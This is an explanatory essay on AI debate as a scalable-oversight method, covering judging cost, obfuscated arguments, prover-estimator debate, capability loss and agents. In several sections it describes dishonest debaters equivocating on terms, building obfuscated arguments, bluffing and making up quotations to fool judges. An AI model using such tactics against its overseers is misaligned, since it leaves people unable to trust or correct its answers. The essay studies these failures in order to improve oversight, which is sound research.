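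Model judges may also be unreliable on the tasks where debate would be most useful. Kenton and colleagues tested their judges on mathematics, and warn that telling sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning may be much harder when a question has no clear right answer. Developers would then need people to check more of the verdicts. Those questions may also take people the longest to judge, so the cost could be closer to the two-hour row of the table than to the five-minute one.

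## Debates that would have to be too long

Even two hours may be too little for a verdict if the debate itself is very long. Wei Dai's 2018 objection about the number of rounds has four steps:

1. The comparison with PSPACE lets the debaters' statements grow longer as the question and answer grow.
2. For security, Irving and colleagues recommend short statements. They worry that a very capable system could manipulate a person through text alone, but think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough.
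3. If statements can't get longer, the debaters need more of them, so the number of rounds has to grow instead.
4. For a novel, a computer program, or advice based on everything known about a user, the number of rounds may be impractically large.

A program of 100,000 lines, at about 40 characters a line, contains about four million characters. Quoting it once would take about 16,000 statements of 250 characters, a limit that OpenAI later used with human debaters. A judge who spent ten seconds on each statement would need about 44 hours.

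Debaters who can keep halving the disputed material need only 22 steps to get from four million characters to one, so they don't have to quote everything. Wei Dai's worry is therefore most serious for answers whose merits can't easily be divided this way.

### What happens if the rounds are capped

A developer could limit the number of rounds, but Wei Dai thought this would favour answers that a debater can defend in a few words. His example was a request for software. To show that a program is well designed, a debater may have to explain its architecture (how its parts fit together), while an opponent needs only one sentence to point out that a rival program runs twice as fast. If arguments about architecture don't fit into the debate, training will reward small, fast programs, which is probably not what the judge wanted.

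In a reply that Wei Dai posted for him, Irving accepted the point about security and agreed that short debates would produce a bias. But he thought that one could also call it a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of", and that it was too early to tell which description was more accurate. He cared whether the model would give misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know."

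To help decide between the two descriptions, researchers could collect pairs of programs where experts with plenty of time agree that the slower program is much better designed, and then ask a model trained on short debates which program is better. An answer that a short debate can't establish this would fit Irving's description, while a confident recommendation of the faster program would fit Wei Dai's.

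Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it could show that the ignorance was justified. They illustrated this with a game that may last a very long time. Alice says that nobody can settle the result within 100 moves. She then plays to prolong the game while Bob plays to win quickly, and if Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. A developer would notice if a model claimed ignorance so often that it was useless. It would be harder to notice a model that should admit ignorance but doesn't, if its opponent can't show that it should.

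Even an honest "I don't know" has a practical drawback. Someone who asks for a program still wants one, so the model has to choose some design. It could warn that it can't vouch for the design, but a competitor's model might write a better program.

Wei Dai saw a similar bias against answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, as the case for a particular architecture often does. The 2018 proposal had debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. But even an honest, well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some points and underconfident about others. An opponent can study half of the debater's points for twice as long and attack the one that turns out to be most overstated. Christiano was fairly optimistic about fixing this, and suggested training a model to predict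 how a debate on each subquestion would turn out.

### Showing the judge only the disputed part

The 2018 proposal already included a way to handle answers that are too large to read. Its example is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Either debater can reveal small parts of both answers. The same method works for large questions, such as one about a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, where a debater can show the judge one small region.

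The debaters must not be able to falsify what they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin. Keeping most of an answer hidden may also be safer, because Alice can warn the judge about a harmful answer from Bob without the judge having to read it.

For software, this works well when the fault is in one place. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. One debater, the author, wrote the code. The other, the reviewer, claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, where the code relies on a library written by someone else. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the working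 system uses a different version. The judge only has to check which version the system uses, and the debate would not be any longer if the program were ten times the size.

Architecture is harder because no single excerpt shows it. Bob could show two badly entangled parts of Alice's program, but the rest might be fine. He would do better to make a claim about the whole program, for example that adding a new currency would require editing 60 files in hers and only two in his. If Alice disputes the count, they can keep dividing the list of files until they disagree about just one.

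Irving and colleagues recommend this approach whenever an answer depends on many pieces of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence, and the other may challenge any part of the summary. They expect it to work perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in counting files, but are unsure about other cases. One such case is deciding whether easier maintenance is worth a slower program, which the judge would have to do without having seen most of either program.

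A debate can also be hard to follow even when each step is easy to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements with a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. This is enough in theory, just as a novice can check a game of Go move by move, but they suspect that people would make more mistakes in practice. They suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points in the debate. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the method isn't working.

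### Short debates between people

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried out debates between people at OpenAI. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a wrong one. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

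Free-form debates did not work reliably. The dishonest debater often evaded questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Both sides tended to repeat their best points instead of closing in on a disagreement. The debates remained unreliable even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The researchers then made the format much stricter. In each round, a debater had 250 characters for a claim and its supporting points, and another 250 for objections to the other side. The next round dealt with just one disputed objection, and whoever won the final round won the debate. The judge no longer had to weigh two long arguments against each other, but the debaters had too little room to define their terms.

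In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. The ice alone does displace more water afterwards, but the total displacement need not increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever part of the argument the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that supported it. The honest debater could not reliably explain this trick in so few characters.

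The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent. That copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its definition to suit. The questioner can show the judge any inconsistent answers, while consistent answers hold the opponent to one meaning. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only what a debater chooses to quote, so the debaters can exchange many more words without using up the judge's time.

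Some arguments were still too big for the debaters themselves. Barnes discovered one when she played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the distances were unequal, and she couldn't find the mistake in that argument. Under the rules, the judge would assume that an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show where it went wrong.

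### Obfuscated arguments

By December 2020, the researchers had concluded that this was a general problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call it the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is so long that neither debater can feasibly find the flaw in it, even though both know there is one.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater says yes and supports this with a standard test showing that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can divide that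 range in the same way, and so on. The debate will almost always end at a small range that contains no factor.

The halving method for counting primes avoids this difficulty by assuming that Bob knows which half is wrong. If he has to guess, and there is only one flaw, his chance of finding it halves with every step, falling to about one in a million after 20 steps. A debate can therefore be short enough for the judge and still fail, because the debaters would have to repeat it an impractical number of times to find the error.

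Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in the proof of the primality test, so failing to find a factor proves little. They had more trouble with the physics questions they were studying. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions, and the judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest argument.

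The dishonest debater builds such an argument by choosing a subclaim that sounds reasonable but has only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defend each point in the same way. After many repetitions, they will either be defending something true or have accumulated enough unchallenged falsehoods to support almost anything.

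Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano started writing out two of them and reached around 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final details, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert with years of experience may be right to feel 90% confident, yet be unable to write out a case that a layperson could check.

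The evidence for all this came from a small group of people debating mostly physics. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. The question matters because another physicist, or a more capable model, might solve a problem that the first physicist could not.

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their entire arguments beforehand, so that each could quote the other's. Barnes thought this was close to how people would run debate in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limitation, since one debater has to write down every step.

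### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors designed prover-estimator debate to avoid obfuscated arguments without making anyone write out the full case. One debater, Alice the prover, defends an answer, and the other, Bob the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability for it.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
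3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and she earns more for larger errors. An error shows up when Bob's probability for a claim is inconsistent with the probabilities he later gives for its parts, or with the person's final verdict.

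Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can only guess, so she will probably choose a true one, and Bob's estimate will be ten percentage points too low. If she breaks that subclaim into ten more, he can give each a 99% chance, and his error will probably shrink to one point. Bob can therefore keep Alice's gain very small without finding the flaw.

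But Bob can also cast doubt on a true answer by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ.

The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. By contrast, a proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10.

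Stability also affects how many debates training would need. If Bob searched at random for a flaw among *q* subclaims in each of *d* rounds, he might need about *q<sup>d</sup>* debates to find it once. With a stable argument, the model can start to learn after roughly *ρ<sup>d</sup>* debates. For ten subclaims and four rounds, ignoring constant factors, random search would take 10,000 debates, while a stable argument with a ρ of 4 would take 256. There is no such reduction for the ten-step proof.

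Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that her argument raises. If a model reaches a correct answer only by intuition and can't break it down into claims it can answer, the method won't help. If the only arguments it can find are unstable, it will lose on average even when its answer is true. Irving described a similar bias in 2018, but here there is a precise condition for which answers are excluded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions could leave mathematical claims to proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

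The method needs little human work, because people judge only the last claim in each debate, but Bob may need a lot of computation. The theorem limits his computation to a modest multiple of Alice's only if each claim has few subclaims, because the limit includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Real training might need far less. Using fewer subclaims would lower the limit, but it would also leave less room for ρ to be much smaller than *q*. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which would add to the computation.

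Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, is still purely theoretical and leaves experiments with language models to later work.

If prover-estimator debate works in practice, it could help with the software that worried Wei Dai. Alice might support her architecture with many separate signs of good design, so that a few mistakes would not overturn her conclusion. She could still pick out Bob's worst estimate, much as Wei Dai feared that Bob would pick out hers, but the theorem limits how much she can gain by doing so. People would still have to be able to judge the individual signs, and the debaters would have to agree on a rule for how those signs add up to a good design.

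## Whether training for debate makes a model weaker

Even if a developer can afford the judges and keep the debates short, debate may produce a weaker model than other training methods would. Debate would then fall short on performance competitiveness, because the finished model couldn't do all the work people want from it.

Irving and colleagues hoped that training for debate wouldn't make a model weaker. They wrote that at the game's equilibria, debaters might be "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI", meaning AI trained with no safety measures. Debate changes what a model is rewarded for but doesn't limit its design, so a developer can use whatever kind of network works best.

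The same paper also gives a reason to doubt this:

1. A network of a given size has a limited capacity to learn.
2. Winning a debate may take skills that aren't needed for knowing the answer, such as anticipating objections and persuading a judge.
3. Capacity that goes into these skills isn't available for finding answers.
4. A model trained by debate would then be weaker than one of the same size trained in another way, and developers would be less likely to use it.

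How much debate training weakens a model depends on how much the skills of debating and answering questions overlap. To refute a false claim about a drug trial, a model has to understand the trial, which also helps it answer questions about the trial. Today's language models also learn a good deal about arguing during pretraining, before any debate training. If arguing takes a roughly fixed amount of capacity, the loss should matter less as models grow, though it may not if harder questions need much subtler arguments.

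### Reasons to expect little loss

Irving and colleagues offer three replies. One is that training a model directly can also require extra components. Many reinforcement learning methods use a second network during training to estimate the model's future reward, which makes learning less erratic. The finished system doesn't need that network. Amplification similarly trains a module to ask subquestions, but only the part that answers questions is needed after training.

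This reply works best when the extra skills are in a separate network, because training then uses more memory but the product loses nothing. In self-play, one network usually learns both roles, so the product carries skills that its users may never need. Repeating the experiment by Kenton and colleagues with two networks instead of one would show how much sharing a network reduces accuracy.

A more optimistic reply is that arguing against oneself is a good way to think. People often fail to look for objections to their own views, and a model that practises looking for them might give better answers. Irving and colleagues add that a strong enough model might learn to argue against itself internally without any debate training. In that case, debate would take up little extra capacity, but it would also help less.

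The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives this idea mixed support. Late in training, the critic often correctly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic mostly bluffed and regularly made up quotations from the solver's work. It's hard to see how practising this kind of bluffing would make a model better at mathematics.

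The researchers also trained the critic separately, using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for that, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This looks like the gap between knowing the right answer and arguing for it well that worried debate's inventors. However, Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy, and a larger model wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

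The remaining reply is that people may not want answers that a model can't explain. A stronger model trained without debate might be less trustworthy, and so dangerous to use. Irving and colleagues think waiting for strong systems trained by debate would still bring most of the benefits, if the delay was acceptable.

On this view, debate may produce a weaker model, but the loss is worth it. This assumes that debate leads to answers people can follow, which depends on what the judge rewards. Kenton and colleagues used a judge that ruled only on the final answer, and the solver trained by debate still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

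### What debate could reach in theory

Hubinger sees a strong theoretical argument that debate could be performance competitive. With cross-examination, debaters of unlimited strength can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP. He credits the proof to the 2020 write-up by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues.

NEXP is like NP, except that a solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains every problem in PSPACE, which was the limit for the original form of debate.

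For example, suppose a short program describes a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and can tell whether a line joins any two of them. Alice claims that every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour, but she could never write out the colouring. Bob picks two joined points and asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the first and another copy for the colour of the second. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so they can't adjust their answers to fit. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed colouring Alice uses must give some pair of joined points the same colour, and a Bob with unlimited computing power can find that pair. The judge only has to check that the points are joined and compare their colours.

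Hubinger contrasts this with two other proposals, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling, which provably reach NP. But he adds that no real model will be arbitrarily strong, so the practical difference between NP and NEXP might be very small. In the example, a real Bob might have no feasible way to find the clash among 10<sup>30</sup> points.

Irving and colleagues describe a similar gap between theory and practice in simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. In theory, the question could specify all the random numbers in advance, which would keep the problem within PSPACE. But they think practical systems probably couldn't learn to play this version, especially if the simulation was chaotic.

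These results assume unlimited capacity, so they don't address the worry about capacity. They also require a good enough judge, and Irving and colleagues left open whether people are good enough.

### When debate suits the problem

Debate might compete most easily on problems that people can turn into games like Go. Few problems are naturally two-player zero-sum games, but Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that researchers have recast theorem proving and some combinatorial problems as such games. They take this as some evidence that debate could compete with other methods on a wider range of tasks, though they say it is unclear how wide.

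Their mathematical model also shows how debate could make a model's answers worse without using up any capacity. In a "feature debate", both debaters know every fact, or feature, about the world. The question has a true answer between 0 and 1. The debaters state answers *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, then take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to *N* each. The judge uses the revealed features to form an estimate *e*, and the first debater's reward is

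|*e* − *a*<sub>2</sub>| − |*e* − *a*<sub>1</sub>|

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. If the true answer depends on no more than *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the truth is the best answer to give. If the true answer depends on even one more feature, the debate's result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose each debater can reveal three features, and the question is whether a string of four random bits contains an odd number of ones. Both debaters have the correct answer, but the judge learns nothing useful until all four bits are visible, and either debater can prevent that by revealing irrelevant features instead. The judge's estimate then stays at 50%, so a debater does best by answering 50% instead of giving the correct answer. Training with an answer key would give a model no incentive to do this.

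Weighing evidence can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Five independent facts support it, multiplying the odds by 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2, and two facts count against it, each dividing the odds by 4. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. If each debater can reveal only two facts, both will choose their strongest. The judge will then arrive at odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%, and training would reward the model for giving that answer.

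Kovařík and Carey used a very simple model, and they consider letting debaters make broader claims a promising improvement. In the first example, a debater could state whether each half of the string contained an odd number of ones. If the opponent disputed one half, the debaters could keep dividing it until they reached a single bit.

### Experiments that measure the judge

Most experiments with language models test whether debate helps a judge choose the right answer, often by giving the debaters a text that the judge can't see. These experiments show whether debate could provide a good training signal, but not whether training for debate makes the debaters better or worse at answering questions.

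*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them for the task. They used stronger models, chose the best of several possible speeches, and had models criticise and revise their own work. According to Arnesen and colleagues, both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

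Debate also did better than "consultancy", in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues caution that the trend was less clear for debaters at the level of GPT-4, and that the judge was so easily persuaded that it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

Some of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the hidden story. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. Debate again helped with reading comprehension, but the results for other tasks were weaker.

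Arnesen and colleagues went further by training their debaters through self-play, again with stories hidden from the judge. The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and the fully trained model won 67%. This training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy.

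Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after reading a debate and 68% after reading one consultant's case. But it was right 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from giving the judge a case for each answer rather than from rebuttal.

The debaters did learn something useful, as their speeches contained 96% more quoted words by the end of training, while the consultant quoted less than before. But a model can learn to select good quotations for a judge without learning to understand stories better.

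Before self-play in the experiment, the researchers trained the model on transcripts of earlier debates. For every two of these examples, they included one ordinary example of following instructions, so that the model wouldn't lose that ability. This suggests that they took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how large the risk was.

The researchers also let the model choose which of two answers to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. That choice is close to what a finished system would give its users. However, they measured this before self-play and used it to sort questions by difficulty, so the figure doesn't measure whether self-play improved the model's own answers.

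Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem, so debaters couldn't help just by revealing text the judge hadn't seen. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

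| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
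| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The first result fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A stronger debater is therefore not enough to produce a training signal that improves a model. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairs.

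### Experiments that measure the model's own answers

The 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to testing the worry about capacity, because it measured how often the model's own solutions were correct. The model trained by debate scored between the one trained with automatic checks and the one trained with a judge but no critic.

Debate clearly made the model better at mathematics. The model started slightly below the judge, which could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself, and reached 74.7% after debate. It also did better than the version that had no critic, even though that version could devote all its training to solving problems. If learning to criticise did reduce the model's ability, the benefit of better verdicts outweighed the loss.

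Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with automatic checks, leaving the model trained with automatic checks 2.6 points ahead. Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate didn't close more of the gap. They suspect it helped because it kept the judge reliable for longer, so the model went on learning mathematics instead of persuasion. That would explain the improvement even if arguing didn't teach the model to think better.

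To see whether the debaters had stopped improving, the researchers also pitted versions from different stages of training against each other. After about 40% of training, neither the solver nor the critic was improving consistently, and accuracy had levelled off. If this was close to an equilibrium, the debater there was slightly weaker than the model trained with automatic checks. But this particular training method may instead have got stuck.

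Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems in the dataset, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting how much it could write while reasoning. The gain in accuracy may therefore come partly from the model learning to work within that limit.

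*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate as a promising way to train models, but says that stopping debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem. The training experiments used models as judges. If people respond better to good arguments, as the title implies, debate with human judges might train stronger models than these experiments suggest, though it would cost more.

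None of this shows whether training for debate makes a model weaker in general. Neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues compare a debate-trained model's general capability with a conventionally trained model's in their main results. The published descriptions of the experiment by Wells and colleagues mention only mathematics, and a model could improve at the subject it debates while getting worse at programming, writing or following instructions.

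Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one by debate and one by ordinary human feedback, and comparing them on many tasks that neither had practised. The models would have to answer without a debate, since that is how people would normally use them. Training both with the same amount of computation would show how much performance a developer with a fixed budget would give up by using debate. Training both until they stopped improving would better test whether debate lowers the level a model can reach.

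## Answering questions versus taking actions

A model trained by debate could answer every question well and still be unable to do much of the work people want from AI. For example, a warehouse robot has to move boxes, so a model that can only describe how to stack them would not be enough. In that case, debate would fail Hubinger's test of performance competitiveness, even if the training were cheap and the answers were excellent.

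### Where answering ends and acting begins

A question-answering system only outputs answers, which someone else may act on. An agent takes a sequence of actions in an environment, and each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tools" from agents by what they do after calculating which action would score best on some measure. A tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver can ignore. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes this passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argues that people won't be satisfied with tools for long.

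A model that writes code but doesn't run it is harder to classify. If a programmer asks for a script, reads it and decides whether to run it, the model has answered a question. But the model is acting if another program immediately runs the script and returns any errors for the model to fix, even though the model still produces only text.

A programmer who runs every script the model writes without reading it falls between these two cases. The programmer still formally makes the decision, but the effect on the computer is the same as if the model had run the script. Branwen expects this to happen often, because people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

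For debate, it matters most whether the model has to see the effect of one output before choosing the next. A model that writes one script can defend it in one debate. A model that repairs a failing system over several hours makes hundreds of choices, and nobody can debate the later ones until the earlier ones have taken effect.

### The case that debate covers too little

The doubt about scope has four steps:

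1. In its basic form, debate trains a model to answer questions.
2. Much of the economic value of advanced AI will come from systems that act.
3. A person who carries out a model's answers can't always replace such a system, because people are too slow or too expensive.
4. Developers will therefore train those systems in some other way, and debate will do little to make them safe.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the simple version of debate "does not capture many tasks we care about." Hubinger raised a broader doubt in a July 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, saying that a finished debater is "only going to be able to solve these language problems." He left open whether that would be enough to compete.

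He made a clearer distinction when he discussed microscope AI, a proposal in which people study the inside of a trained model to find out what it has learned, then make decisions themselves. He thought this might be enough to replace a chief executive, whose decisions are slow and careful, but might not be enough to manage a factory, which could need very quick responses or fine manipulation. In his written overview, he similarly expected methods that imitate human language to be competitive at general decision-making but not at fine motor control. Neither passage is about debate, but a debater also works in language, so debate is likely to struggle with the same jobs.

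The overview focuses on the difficulty of the problems that debate could solve in theory. It doesn't address whether every job can be framed as a problem with an answer.

By January 2021, people often claimed that question-answering systems would lose out economically to agents, according to the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) writes that he also used to object because he expected question-answering systems to be fairly safe anyway, so a method for aligning them would do nothing about the systems that worried him most.

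Ngo had come to think that the economic claim didn't matter much for the two most important uses of advanced AI. The first is science and technology, where he argued that almost all the value of a major advance lies in the high-level concepts, and that much simpler AI systems could supervise putting them into practice. The second is safety research, where a trustworthy question-answering system could help people learn to build trustworthy agents, so even a small lead in such systems could be very helpful.

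This reply is a better argument that debate could be useful than that developers would choose it. A laboratory looking for a new battery material might get most of what it wants from an answer, but a company that sells delivery robots would need a method that trains robots. Ngo acknowledges that recursive reward modelling has an advantage here. It can train systems that act, because models help a person judge another model's behaviour and training rewards the behaviour the person approves of.

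### Whether agents will displace tools

How much the scope of debate matters depends on how far people will prefer agents to systems that only advise. Branwen argues that they will prefer agents nearly everywhere, partly because people slow a process down. He relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, then

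maximum speed-up = 1/*h*

If a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed. The person's share of the delay also grows as the model gets faster. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to reach a decision and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. A new model that needs only one second would cut the total from twenty minutes to just over ten, nearly all of it the person's time.

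People can also make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs during a game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, he writes, teams were increasingly winning because their opponents' human members made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

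He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose only to answer questions. With enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, the best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool. It may be much better, because it can learn by acting. For example, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

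Much of this second argument doesn't count against debate. Branwen uses "action" broadly, to include a network choosing which parts of an input to focus on and which examples to learn from. A model trained by debate can do all of that and still produce only answers. It would be at a disadvantage only where it needed to act on the outside world, for example by running an experiment. Ngo sees a similar gap in the debate experiments of the time, which did not let debaters make empirical predictions. He points out that people argued for thousands of years and gained little knowledge outside mathematics until they also began to test predictions.

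The engineer Eric Drexler describes a different form of advanced AI, "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, many systems perform particular tasks, including developing new systems, and together they can do whatever people might want from one very general agent. Some of the products are agents, but progress doesn't depend on them.

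Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. An advisory system can set out several options with their likely costs, benefits and risks, and a person can choose among them. He also distinguishes between taking part in a process and monitoring it from outside. This partly answers Branwen's point about delay, because someone who monitors AI research from outside doesn't have to approve each step. But the applications that matter most here are those that act on the world, and Drexler treats them as a separate case with its own concerns.

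Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model was controversial from the start. Ngo discussed it with Drexler several times but remained sceptical of many of its conclusions, as he explained in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Hubinger cites Drexler's report when he asks whether truly general systems are economically necessary.

Even if Drexler is right, the economy he describes still contains many agents, such as self-driving cars. Debate could help to train the advisers and planners, but developers would need another method for the cars. Debate would therefore miss a smaller share of AI's value than if Drexler were wrong, but it would still miss some.

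AI companies have since worked hard to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to ordinary commercial motives, since users want agents. Its writers are campaigning against the development of such systems, but Branwen gave the same explanation in advance. This supports his prediction about what people would buy. Drexler's claim that people will keep strategic decisions for themselves could still prove correct.

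### One debate per action

Debate's inventors had not meant to confine it to questions. The abstract of their paper describes a debate that begins with "a question or proposed action". For a system that operates a robot, they prescribe one debate per action, because the system can't work out what to do next until it has taken the previous action. Each choice becomes an answer to the question "What should be done next?":

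1. Both debaters see the current situation, including the results of earlier actions.
2. Each debater proposes an action.
3. They argue in short statements, and the judge names the winner.
4. The system acts, the situation changes, and a new debate begins.

Each debate is a separate game, though debaters may use what they learned in earlier ones. After training, the debates can stop, and the system chooses an action and carries it out. Irving and colleagues left experiments on this version to later work.

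The gap between answering questions and taking actions can be small. In Go, for example, a program that correctly answers "What is the best move?" on every turn is playing the game.

Nobody has to debate or judge after training, so people slow down only the training itself. Amdahl's law is therefore much less of a problem for debate than for a tool that waits for a person's approval. A robot trained by debate could react as quickly as one trained in any other way.

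That slowdown could be severe. Suppose a task takes 400 actions and each action is debated in six statements. One training episode, meaning one run through the task, would contain 2,400 statements. At five minutes a verdict, people would need 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to judge it. If a reward predictor handled 99% of the debates, people would judge only four, which would take 20 minutes. But 10,000 episodes would still require more than 3,300 hours of human judging, plus the computation to generate 24 million statements.

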